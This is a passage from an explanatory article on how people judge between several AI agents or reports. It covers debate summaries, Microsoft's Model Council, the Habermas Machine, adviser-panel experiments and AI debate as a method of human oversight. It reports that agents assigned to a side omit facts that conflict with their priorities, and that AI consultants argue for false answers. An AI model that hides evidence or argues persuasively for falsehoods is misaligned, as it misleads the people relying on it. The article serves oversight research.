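| Shared evidence | Support ends in six weeks, and the vendor provides a migration tool |
| Interpretation for migrating | The deadline is the greater risk, and the tool makes failure unlikely |
| Interpretation for waiting | A failed migration without a working backup could lose a week of orders |
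| Missing information | The result of a test restore |

The matrix does not select an option, and its last field gives the engineer a test that could settle much of the argument. The shared-evidence field is less reliable because it is meant for facts that both agents accept. If one agent ignores an inconvenient fact, the summary could leave it out or present it as the other agent's interpretation.

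Agents with assigned sides do ignore such facts. In tests by Pačes-Wiles and colleagues, the Corporate Executive agent alone answered 23 of 27 question parts and left out some evidence that conflicted with its priorities. When both agents spoke, they covered 26 or 27 parts, depending on which spoke first, so the reply supplied most of what was missing.

Fifteen people then used the system to prepare for a simulated town hall meeting. They also prepared with the map and documents alone, and with an ordinary chatbot added. The researchers saw participants check a claim 21 times when they had the full system, 12 times when they had the chatbot and five times when they had neither. They treat these counts as descriptive. The full system added several features at once, so the effect of the matrix is unknown. One participant took agreement between the two agents as a sign that a claim was credible,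 although both agents used the same model and the same evidence.

### Two full reports and a summary

Researcher is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft blog post (gauravanand, 2026), describes its Model Council mode, which sends the same request to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Each writes a complete report with its own citations. A third model, the judge, reads both reports and writes a cover letter about where they agree, where they differ, and what only one of them found. The reports can differ in, for example, the size of an effect or how they frame the problem. According to Microsoft's help page, the user can then choose one report or combine them, and the feature is available only to customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme.

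The shop's engineer might see this above the two reports:

- **Agreement:** The shop should migrate before support ends.
- **Divergence:** Report A recommends this Sunday. Report B recommends waiting for a successful test restore.
- **Unique to report A:** The vendor's migration tool supports the shop's database version.
- **Unique to report B:** The files contain no record of a test restore.

In Model Council, the models write their reports in parallel and neither reads the other's, so it is not multi-agent debate. Neither model can persuade the other to drop its position, and the reports can't lose facts during discussion as debating agents do. But objections also go unanswered. If report A doesn't mention the backup, the engineer can't tell whether the model judged the problem minor or missed it. A follow-up question to both models would help.

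When two reports disagree, the engineer has no majority to follow. The judge's summary could still influence the engineer by describing one report more favourably or listing its findings first. The announcement does not name the judge model. If it belonged to the same family as one of the models that wrote the reports, it might be biased towards familiar reasoning or style. Developers could test for this by swapping judges and comparing their summaries.

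The announcement also reports a benchmark gain, but for a separate feature, Critique, not Model Council. In Critique, one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves it, so the user receives a single report. On DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points (13.88%) higher than the best system in the original benchmark paper. Critique may improve the text by resolving differences that Model Council would show the user.

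Neither the announcement from gauravanand nor the help page contains data on users' choices, such as how often people open both reports or whether they pick the more accurate one. Microsoft tells users that they can choose "with higher confidence", but people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Researchers could usefully test this by giving people pairs of reports in which one has a known error, showing the cover letter to only half of the participants, and comparing how often each group chooses the report without the error.

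### One statement for people who disagree

In the Habermas Machine, the competing positions come from people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed it mainly at Google DeepMind and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through rational discussion. It works as follows:

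1. The members of a small group, usually five people, each write a private opinion on a social or political question.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The program holds a simulated election with these rankings to choose the statements it will show.
4. The members rank these statements themselves, and a real vote selects the winner.
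5. Each member writes a private critique of the winning statement.
6. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members vote again.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both elections use a voting rule that prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. If five versions of "migrate now" ran against "wait", "wait" would not win just because supporters of migrating were divided among the five.

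Suppose three people at the shop want to migrate this week and two, including the warehouse manager, want to wait. The first winning statement might be, "We should migrate this week, at a quiet time for the website." The warehouse manager objects that the website's quiet hours are the warehouse's busiest, and that nobody has tested the backup. The revised statement could then be, "We should migrate before support ends, after a successful test restore and at a time that suits the warehouse."

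The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received instructions and could earn a bonus for statements the group liked best, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words versus 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators had no critique round, so the comparison did not test who was better at responding to objections.

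Participants in three further groups preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. The effort they had put into writing critiques could explain this preference, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine sometimes ignored them. Participants ranked the statements higher when the machine had used the critiques.

### How much weight the minority received

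Tessler and colleagues estimated the minority's influence from the text of the statements. A program converted each opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then treated the group's statement as a weighted average of the majority's and minority's opinions. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

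If the majority's average opinion is +1 and the minority's is −1, a minority weight of 0.29 places the statement at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 places it at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The critiques moved the statement towards the minority, but it stayed on the majority's side.

This roughly measures the general direction of a text, since the positions of the opinions correlated at 0.64 with people's own ratings of their views. It does not show whether a particular objection survived, because a statement could move towards the people who want to wait by sounding more cautious, without mentioning the backup. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's view.

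The process also changed people's minds. In one set of groups, the proportion with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, but agreement did not increase in another set where participants only read and rated each other's opinions. In rounds that began with disagreement, support grew for the majority 29% to 32% of the time and for the minority 20% to 26% of the time. This may be a success for political questions. At an approval gate, it makes a record of the original opinions more important, because a person who sees only the final ones will underestimate how divided the group had been.

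Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, the participants discussed nine questions, including ones about immigration and the minimum wage. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and agreement within groups rose again. The results were therefore not limited to people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform, but the same team ran the replication with the same system.

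### Is agreement the right goal?

In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) warns that language models can create "illusions of consensus" by producing generic statements that most people can accept. Her article is mainly about Polis, an online platform where participants vote on short comments and a program finds the comments that different opinion groups support. A Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one trial because its leader saw no connection between the contents of the comments that supposedly formed a consensus.

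This example applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, which reads people's reasons and lets them object to its text. The wider criticism is harder to dismiss. Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to maximise endorsement, and leaving out a difficult point can be an easy way to increase endorsement. They reply that a statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of an unresolved disagreement.

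*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. In the Habermas Machine, participants write to a program and never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues accept that this may sacrifice non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. A meeting could be worth more than a well-written statement to a shop whose warehouse and engineering staff will have to work together during the migration.

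The machine also does not check facts, so if everyone wrongly believed that the backup had passed a test, it could produce a popular statement based on that mistake. It is better suited to deciding how much disruption the staff will accept than to finding out whether the backup works. The procedure would make less sense with AI agents in place of the staff, because the agents have no stake in the outcome and their endorsement would not make the decision fairer.

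### Choosing what the engineer reads

One way to compare the displays is to follow the fact on which the minority's case depends.

| Display | Where the engineer could find the untested backup | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Decision packet | Residual objections or minority report | The agents drop the option or the summary plays down the objection |
| EJAI's matrix | Missing information or one side's interpretation | Neither agent mentions it, or the summary omits it |
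| Model Council | One of the reports and perhaps the cover letter | The cover letter omits it and the engineer doesn't read that report |
| Habermas Machine | A condition in the group's statement | The group prefers a statement without it |

Reading the full reports is the best protection against a bad summary, but it takes time. At 240 words a minute, two 3,000-word reports would take 25 minutes to read, while a 300-word cover letter would take just over a minute. Few people will read both reports for every decision, so the summary often determines which reasons they see.

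How much harm an omission does depends on how often the minority is right. In the earlier invented set of 100 split cases, the careful person's nine rescues produced a net gain of 5.5 cases. Suppose instead that the person reads only a summary, which omits the decisive reason in a third of the cases where the minority is right. If the person never rescues a position without seeing that reason, nine rescues become six and the net gain falls to 2.5 cases. Linking each sentence in the summary to the original text would help people check what the summary includes, but not find what it leaves out. To find omissions, the engineer needs at least a short statement from each agent in its own words.

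A preselected option saves effort and gives the workflow a default action, but it may also make people less willing to choose anything else. Suppose the majority's option is always preselected and this halves both rescues and wrongful overrides. The careful person's gain then drops from 5.5 cases to 2.75, while a person who wrongly overrides 20% of correct majorities loses 2.5 cases instead of five. Preselection could therefore protect the shop from a poor reviewer while wasting some of a good reviewer's skill. A neutral list makes better use of a good reviewer but gives less protection from a poor one. Developers should vary the list's order so that the same kind of position doesn't always come first.

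*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a display that leaves the choice open. A panel beside a live discussion between a user and several AI agents lists points of agreement, open questions and the arguments for each claim. All 12 participants in a user study said it helped them consider several perspectives, though one found the map of arguments harder to understand than the rest of the panel. The study did not test whether they made better decisions. A language model writes the panel, as it does Model Council's cover letter, so the selection of content can be biased even when the layout is neutral.

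Merging positions is most useful when it produces a new plan. "Restore the backup on a test machine tonight, and migrate on Sunday if it works" addresses the minority's objection and still meets the deadline. "Migrate soon, with proper attention to backups" might win as much support, but the engineer could not tell whether it permits a migration on Sunday without a test. If a merged statement replaces the original positions, it also turns a choice gate into a yes-or-no gate. Showing the original positions beside the merged statement would let the engineer see what each side gave up and return to one of them if the compromise is too vague to carry out.

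## One, three or five AI advisers: the University of Tokyo experiment

The engineer at the online shop has to weigh several positions, and having more of them may not lead to a better decision. At the University of Tokyo, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, compared people who received advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser gave an answer and a reason on its own, without debating the others, so the experiment tests the person's choice without the discussion that comes before it at the shop.

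### How the experiment worked

The 348 participants came from Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Of these, 260 took part in the comparison of panel sizes and 88 in a later test of human-like advisers. Each person worked on one of three prediction tasks:

- **Income.** Did a person in the United States earn more than $50,000 a year? The profile listed seven facts, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, and reflected conditions around 1994.
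- **Recidivism.** Would a defendant in Broward County, Florida, reoffend within two years? The profile had eight facts, mostly about the criminal record and current charge.
- **Dating.** Would someone at a speed-dating event want to meet their partner again? The profile had 11 facts, including ratings of the partner's attractiveness and sincerity.

Each participant judged 50 cases. For each case, they gave a first answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. They then read the advisers' answers and explanations one at a time. To prove they had read the advice, they ticked the facts each adviser had emphasised. Finally, they answered again and gave a new confidence rating.

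The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction through a series of questions about the facts in a profile. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on 500 other cases and kept 30 to 36 that each got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right. Every adviser was therefore 70% accurate, but they made different mistakes. The software drew one, three or five trees at random for each participant.

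GPT-4o received each tree's prediction and the three facts that had contributed most to it, then wrote an explanation of how those facts led to the prediction. Wrong predictions therefore came with explanations from the same capable model as correct ones. The trees used only the facts on the participant's screen, so a dissenting adviser could draw attention to a neglected fact but could not reveal a new one. At the shop, the dissenting agent might be the only one to mention the untested backup.

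### Accuracy by panel size

Participants averaged 64% accuracy before seeing any advice. In the income task, mean accuracy after advice was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy after advice was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. Both differences were statistically significant, equivalent to about 1.5 more correct answers out of 50 in the income task and 2 more in the dating task. Panel size had no significant effect in the recidivism task. Five advisers did not produce significantly higher accuracy than one in any task, although the difference in the dating task was close to significant (*p* = 0.064).

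These gains look less impressive given that a participant who always copied one adviser would have scored 70%. Participants with one adviser barely matched that score in the income task, and the median participant in the dating task scored below it even with three advisers.

The panel's majority is a fairer baseline for a choice gate. If advisers are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. The trees had learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped and their majorities were probably less accurate than this. Still, people with three advisers could score higher than people with one because they had better advice. The 73.7% in the income task would be a success for human choice only if the majority alone did worse.

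Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that there may be an optimal panel size. The tests that found a benefit compared three advisers with one, so they don't establish that three are better than five. Each group had only 26 to 32 people, too few to rule out a modest gain from five advisers. Participants with five advisers also had to complete 250 reading checks in one sitting, compared with 50 for participants with one, and fatigue could have reduced the benefit of the extra advice.

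### Measuring whether people relied on the right advice

Tsuchiya and Baba used two measures of appropriate reliance, and both covered only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. When the advisers disagreed with each other, "the advice" meant the majority's answer.

- **Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR)** applies when the person was wrong and the majority was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the correct answer.
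- **Relative positive self-reliance (RSR)** applies when the person was right and the majority was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept the correct answer.

| Task | Advisers | Final answers that matched the majority | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 86% | 59% | 49% |
| Income | 3 | 89% | 65% | 38% |
| Income | 5 | 88% | 69% | 51% |
| Recidivism | 1 | 80% | 36% | 73% |
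| Recidivism | 3 | 83% | 43% | 68% |
| Recidivism | 5 | 85% | 42% | 73% |
| Dating | 1 | 82% | 42% | 56% |
| Dating | 3 | 81% | 48% | 58% |
| Dating | 5 | 79% | 40% | 61% |

The only significant effect of panel size here is the rise in matching answers from 80% to 85% in the recidivism task. The task seems to matter more, since people deferred most on incomes and trusted themselves most on recidivism, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to the high stakes of a judicial decision.

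Subtracting RSR from 100% gives the rate at which people abandoned a correct answer to follow a wrong majority. Comparing this with the rate at which they switched to a correct majority shows how selective they were. With three advisers in the income task, people switched to a wrong majority almost as often (62%) as to a correct one (65%). The largest difference between the two rates is 20 percentage points, for five advisers in the income task, and in most rows of the table it is about 10 points or less.

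RAIR and RSR correspond only partly to the rates of rescue and wrongful override. Each question had two possible answers, so if a panel split and its majority was wrong, its minority was right. Someone who started with the correct minority answer and kept it made a rescue, and RSR measures how often that happened. Someone who kept a wrong minority answer when the majority was correct made a wrongful override. The rate of these overrides is 100% minus RAIR.

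Data are missing for all the participants who began on the majority's side. Some of them may have moved to the minority because a dissenting adviser persuaded them, and showing the dissent makes the clearest difference in those decisions. Without these data, it is impossible to calculate the overall rescue and override rates needed to compare the participants with a majority vote.

### What a lone dissenter changes

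A panel of three advisers could be unanimous or split two to one. A panel of five could be unanimous or split four to one or three to two. Each cell below shows RAIR first and RSR second.

| Panel | Income | Recidivism | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimous | 90% / 21% | 54% / 42% | 59% / 32% |
| Three, split 2–1 | 46% / 60% | 31% / 75% | 37% / 65% |
| Five, unanimous | 99% / 20% | 68% / 58% | 63% / 44% |
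| Five, split 4–1 | 80% / 51% | 35% / 50% | 43% / 62% |
| Five, split 3–2 | 31% / 68% | 22% / 84% | 24% / 67% |

Unanimous panels strongly influenced people even when the panels were wrong. In the income task, people who started with the right answer gave it up 79% of the time when all three advisers opposed them. This is overreliance, though following unanimous panels was often sensible because they were more likely to be right. In the recidivism and dating tasks, three unanimous advisers significantly raised people's accuracy.

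Participants' final answers matched the majority less often when one adviser dissented. With three advisers, the share that matched fell from 97% to 73% in the income task, from 91% to 70% in the recidivism task and from 93% to 67% in the dating task. With five advisers, it fell from 94% to 85% for recidivism and from 94% to 79% for dating. The drop in the income task, from 99% to 90%, was not significant.

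Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views partly because of this effect. But following the panel less often improves accuracy only if people mostly stop following it when it is wrong. With three advisers, a dissenter made people much more likely to keep a correct answer and much less likely to accept a correction. In the recidivism task, the dissenter roughly halved how often people followed the majority, from 54% to 31% when it was correct and from 58% to 25% when it was wrong.

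A dissenter did not improve final accuracy in cases where people had initially disagreed with the majority. Accuracy was 51% with a dissenter and 57% without one in the income task, 47% and 53% in the recidivism task, and 48% and 57% in the dating task. None of these differences is significant according to the paper's text, but its table marks the income difference as significant. With five advisers, accuracy was higher with one dissenter than without in the income task (75% against 56%, not significant) and lower in the recidivism task (37% against 67%, significant). The single dissenter did not significantly increase RSR in any task with five advisers.

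A rough calculation suggests that people who sided with a dissenter from the start should have given way more often. Take the recidivism task with a two-to-one split, and let *q* be the share of these cases in which the majority was right. People were right in 31% of the cases where the majority was right and 75% of the cases where it was wrong, for an overall accuracy of 47%:

0.31*q* + 0.75(1 − *q*) = 0.47, so *q* ≈ 0.64

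Participants would therefore have been right about 64% of the time if they had always followed the majority, compared with the 47% they achieved. By the same calculation, the majority was right about 64% of the time for income and 61% for dating, while participants were right 51% and 48% of the time. The majority figures are approximate because the published rates are averages across participants, who did not all face the same number of relevant cases.

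Advice from a split panel could still be better than no advice. Participants' accuracy rose significantly after they saw two-to-one and four-to-one panels in all three tasks. It did not change significantly after three-to-two splits, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion and too much information. A simpler explanation is that a three-to-two majority of imperfect advisers is weak evidence, even for people who understand it clearly.

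Four agreeing advisers alone might have raised accuracy as much as the four-to-one panels did, or more, so the rises after those panels don't show that the dissenter helped. Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't control which panels were unanimous. The trees tended to agree on easier cases, so comparing unanimous with split panels mixes the effect of dissent with that of case difficulty. A better test would take cases with a four-to-one split, show all five advisers to half of the participants, and hide the dissenter from the rest. Higher accuracy in the first group could then be attributed to seeing the dissenter.

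Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports only the claim that people agree less with a panel that includes a dissenter. A dissenter may protect the shop from a bad unanimous recommendation, but can also lead the engineer to reject a good majority one.

### Pressure or counting votes?

People may follow a majority because they feel pressure to conform or because they reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that both happened. One participant wrote, "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring," and another described thinking in terms of a majority vote when changing an answer.

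The questionnaire gives only weak evidence that participants felt pressured. When asked whether the AI had pressured them or seemed pushy, participants with three or five advisers gave average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also tested whether people who reported more pressure, or who considered the AI more intelligent than themselves, switched to its answer more often. Three of the 18 correlations were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

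Making the advisers seem more human did not significantly change accuracy or reliance compared with the ordinary three-adviser groups. The 88 people in this condition saw three advisers with photographs, names and a conversational style, and a separate check confirmed that people found these advisers more human-like. Participants reported more autonomy in the income task and found the advice more useful in the dating task. Giving agents names and faces may therefore change how people feel about a panel without improving their choices.

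### When agreement carries no information

In the Tokyo experiment, agreement among the advisers was a useful clue. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) made agreement uninformative and found that people still responded to it. Their 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed every car using only the photographs, only the technical details, and then both. The last assessment was the AI's overall advice. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

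Participants saw either the overall advice alone or the two partial assessments as well, with or without explanations. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the photographs and technical details pointed to the same answer. Agreement between the partial assessments therefore did not indicate whether the overall advice was correct.

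| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Overall advice and its parts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.3% |
| Overall advice with explanation | 63.9% | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| Overall advice and its parts, all with explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance". It rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the fullest, but the last column shows that people with the fullest display caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. They accepted more advice, both correct and wrong, and gained overall because three-quarters of it was correct. They were hardly better at telling the two apart, following correct advice 12.8 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 11.6 points for people with the simplest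 display. Accepting the AI's advice every time would have produced 75% correct decisions, more than even the best group achieved.

Explanations account for part of the improvement. Averaged over both types of display, they raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points, a statistically significant effect. Showing the partial assessments raised it by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

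When the partial assessments agreed, people who saw them followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Seeing the conflict did not make people more critical, although a dissenting adviser in the Tokyo experiment had a large effect. One possible reason is that the car buyers still saw a single overall recommendation, which may have made it look as if the AI had resolved the conflict.

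The participants may have had good reason to trust agreement, since it is usually informative. Nobody told them that it wasn't in this experiment, and they received no feedback that would have let them find out. But both partial assessments came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes.

### Letting people and the AI answer separately

If people struggle to tell good advice from bad, one option is a workflow that doesn't require them to. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

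For two possible answers, this is a majority vote that calls the third voter only when needed. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all three make errors independently. The procedure is right when the first person and the AI are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

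With the Tokyo participants' 64% accuracy before advice and a single tree's 70% accuracy, the result is 0.448 + 0.123 + 0.161, or 73.2%, close to what the income group achieved with three advisers. The second person would have to judge 44% of the cases. The actual accuracy could be lower because real people and AI systems often find the same cases hard.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, classifying reviews, and predicting rearrest. For every case, they combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had worked without AI advice. They compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the advice.

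The rule performed better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The combined estimate of the gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). In four datasets, the interval for the gain included zero, so the evidence for a benefit is stronger overall than for individual tasks. The gain was 5.8 points for rearrest predictions and about 2 points for colonoscopy experts.

Four of the datasets also had versions in which the AI's advice came with explanations or other help. The rule did better than these versions in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task of identifying fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a human tie-breaker was hardly better than chance.

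The advantage came from how the two procedures handled disagreement. When the AI was right and the person had initially disagreed, people with advice switched to the correct answer 34% of the time, while the independent tie-breaker chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people with advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker was right 47% of the time.

The first situation made up 21% of all cases and the second 13%. The rule gained about 0.21 × (71 − 34) = 7.8 points and lost about 0.13 × (80 − 47) = 4.3 points, a net gain of 3.5. This net gain is lower than the published estimate because it uses rounded averages. A developer should look at both the gain and the loss, because the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful.

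The comparison also favours the rule because people with advice decided alone, while the rule required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may come from that extra person and not from keeping the judgements independent. It would be more equal to compare the rule with pairs of people who both received advice. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for tie-breaking, and their data support this. When the second person came from the most accurate third of participants, the rule beat AI advice for first judges of every skill level, but it did worse than AI advice when the second person came from the least accurate third.

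### Where the rule stops working

Every question in the ten datasets had two possible answers, one of them correct. The shop's question is more open. The engineer might write "migrate on Sunday after a test restore" while the AI writes "migrate before support ends", and somebody would have to decide whether those answers agree. If the second person proposes asking the vendor for an extension, there are three answers and no majority. The shop could make everyone choose between "migrate now" and "wait", but that would rule out a test restore tonight, which may be the best option.

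Independent votes also leave out reasons. Suppose the AI votes to wait because it found no record of a successful restore, and two engineers, unaware of this, vote to migrate. The migration is approved, although both engineers might have changed their minds after reading one sentence from the AI. The procedure works best when everyone has the same information and the main problem is judging it correctly. It handles a minority position poorly when that position depends on a fact only one agent has noticed.

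Disagreements about values cause a different problem. If one manager cares most about avoiding an outage and another about finishing early, a tie-breaker adds one more preference, and the decision can depend on who was on duty. When the first person and the AI agree, nobody else is consulted, so the AI in effect gets a vote on how much risk the shop should accept. People with a stake in the outcome may reasonably want someone answerable to them to make that decision.

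A workflow could still use the independent first step by asking the engineer for an answer before showing the agents' positions. If the engineer and the panel disagreed, the gate would then show both sides' reasons. The engineer's first judgement would be free of the agents' influence, and the engineer would still learn that the backup was untested. However, people who commit to an answer may defend it. Berger and colleagues found that people accepted only 34% of correct challenges from the AI, which suggests this risk. For a decision as consequential as the migration, a second engineer who has not yet taken a side could read the reasons and make the final choice.

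## People judging debates between two AI systems

A human approver who reads both sides' reasons and makes the final choice acts as a debate judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a person or a weaker model decides which is right, and developers can use the verdicts to train the debaters. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge can recognise a correct answer they could not have found alone, and training a system to win debates will also train it to be truthful.

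Early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a source text that the judge could not see, and debate then worked better than consultancy, in which one AI (or, in some early experiments, a person) argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped when the text was hidden. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves, which suggests that debate had helped partly by showing judges evidence they could not otherwise see. The engineer at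 the online shop falls between these two cases, with access to the backup log but perhaps no time to read it.

### How much people gained from reading a debate

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one is that the country funded exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable.

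Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and in every round neither saw the other's new argument before writing. In the supersonic debate, one debater cited Concorde's commercial service as proof that a market existed. The other insisted that no one had ever achieved reliable supersonic passenger flight, so there was nothing to ban.

The study collected 507 judgements, each from a different person. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. In each condition, about half held the true belief and half the false one, so the experiment could measure how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again.

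With debate, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy among 80 people went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

Guessing on a two-way choice is right 50% of the time on average, so the judges' final score of 57.6% is modest. They started below 50%, and more than half of their 16-point gain only brought them up to that level. With 92 people, the final score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it does not rule out guessing on its own.

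The pattern of changes is better evidence. After debate, only 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one, while 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer corrected it. If people had been guessing again, many correct answers would have become wrong. The consultants' arguments also changed many minds, but about equally in both directions, with 18 of 41 people losing a right answer and 16 of 39 gaining one.

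Two further groups read a debate and answered again before going on to a discussion, which provides a check on the main result.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate only | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
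| Debate, before discussion with two AI agents | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |

The gains in the last two groups were not significant on their own. Across all three debate groups, about 324 people in total, the figure rose from 48% to 59%. The larger sample makes it more likely that debate really helped, but suggests a gain of about ten points instead of sixteen.

Someone who only wanted the right answer would have done better to ask an AI model. The models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges chose the true statement about 80% of the time without a debate or any instructions about what to believe, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Human judges matter most when there is reason to doubt that the AI's answer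 is honest or correct.

The answer key also has a weakness, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts checked them. For example, they treated as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a careful judge could dispute because printed tissue is not a working organ.

### Whether the benefit carries over to related questions

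Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After learning about Concorde, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.56% on the first question and 58.43% on the second.

Carro and colleagues' results do not establish that the benefit of debate transferred, although the researchers say it appeared to. When they tested whether the second score was better than guessing, the *p*-value was 1.0, the highest possible, after correcting for the number of tests in the study. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this far from chance if people were only guessing. Without the correction, the *p*-value would be about 0.14, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

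The argument for transfer is that people scored almost the same whether the final question was the one debated or a related one. The difference was 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −15.0 to +13.3, so the benefit may not have carried over to the related question at all. Since these participants never answered the same question twice, their second question may also have been easier than the first.

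So a good debate about the backup may not improve the engineer's later decision about, say, the migration tool. A gate would need to present the arguments on each question separately.

### Adding more judges

Carro and colleagues also tested panels by sorting 216 people who had judged debates separately into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. The majority answer was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score for human judges. Both gains were statistically significant, but after the debate the weighted vote was correct in only two more groups than the simple majority, which is weak evidence that weighting helps.

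A panel's gain looks larger than an individual's partly because voting magnifies both strengths and weaknesses. If each of three judges is right with probability *p* and they make errors independently, their majority is right with probability:

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

For *p* = 41.3% the result is 37%, and for *p* = 57.6% it is 61%. Voting therefore lowers the score before the debate, when judges are below chance, and raises it after the debate, when they are above chance. Comparing the final scores is a fairer way to estimate what the extra judges add, which is a few percentage points.

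Live discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. People who discussed the question with two AI agents, one arguing for each statement, went from 54.3% to 57.1% accuracy, not a significant change, and also became more confident. If the shop can spare three reviewers, it should collect their votes separately before they talk.

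After a debate, people's confidence was still a useful guide to whether their judgements were correct. Across the debate-only group and the people who later talked with each other, 61% of judgements were correct. This rose to 75% for judgements with a confidence of at least 85, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Confidence still needs to be checked against results, because consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving accuracy.

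### Correct minorities on panels of AI judges

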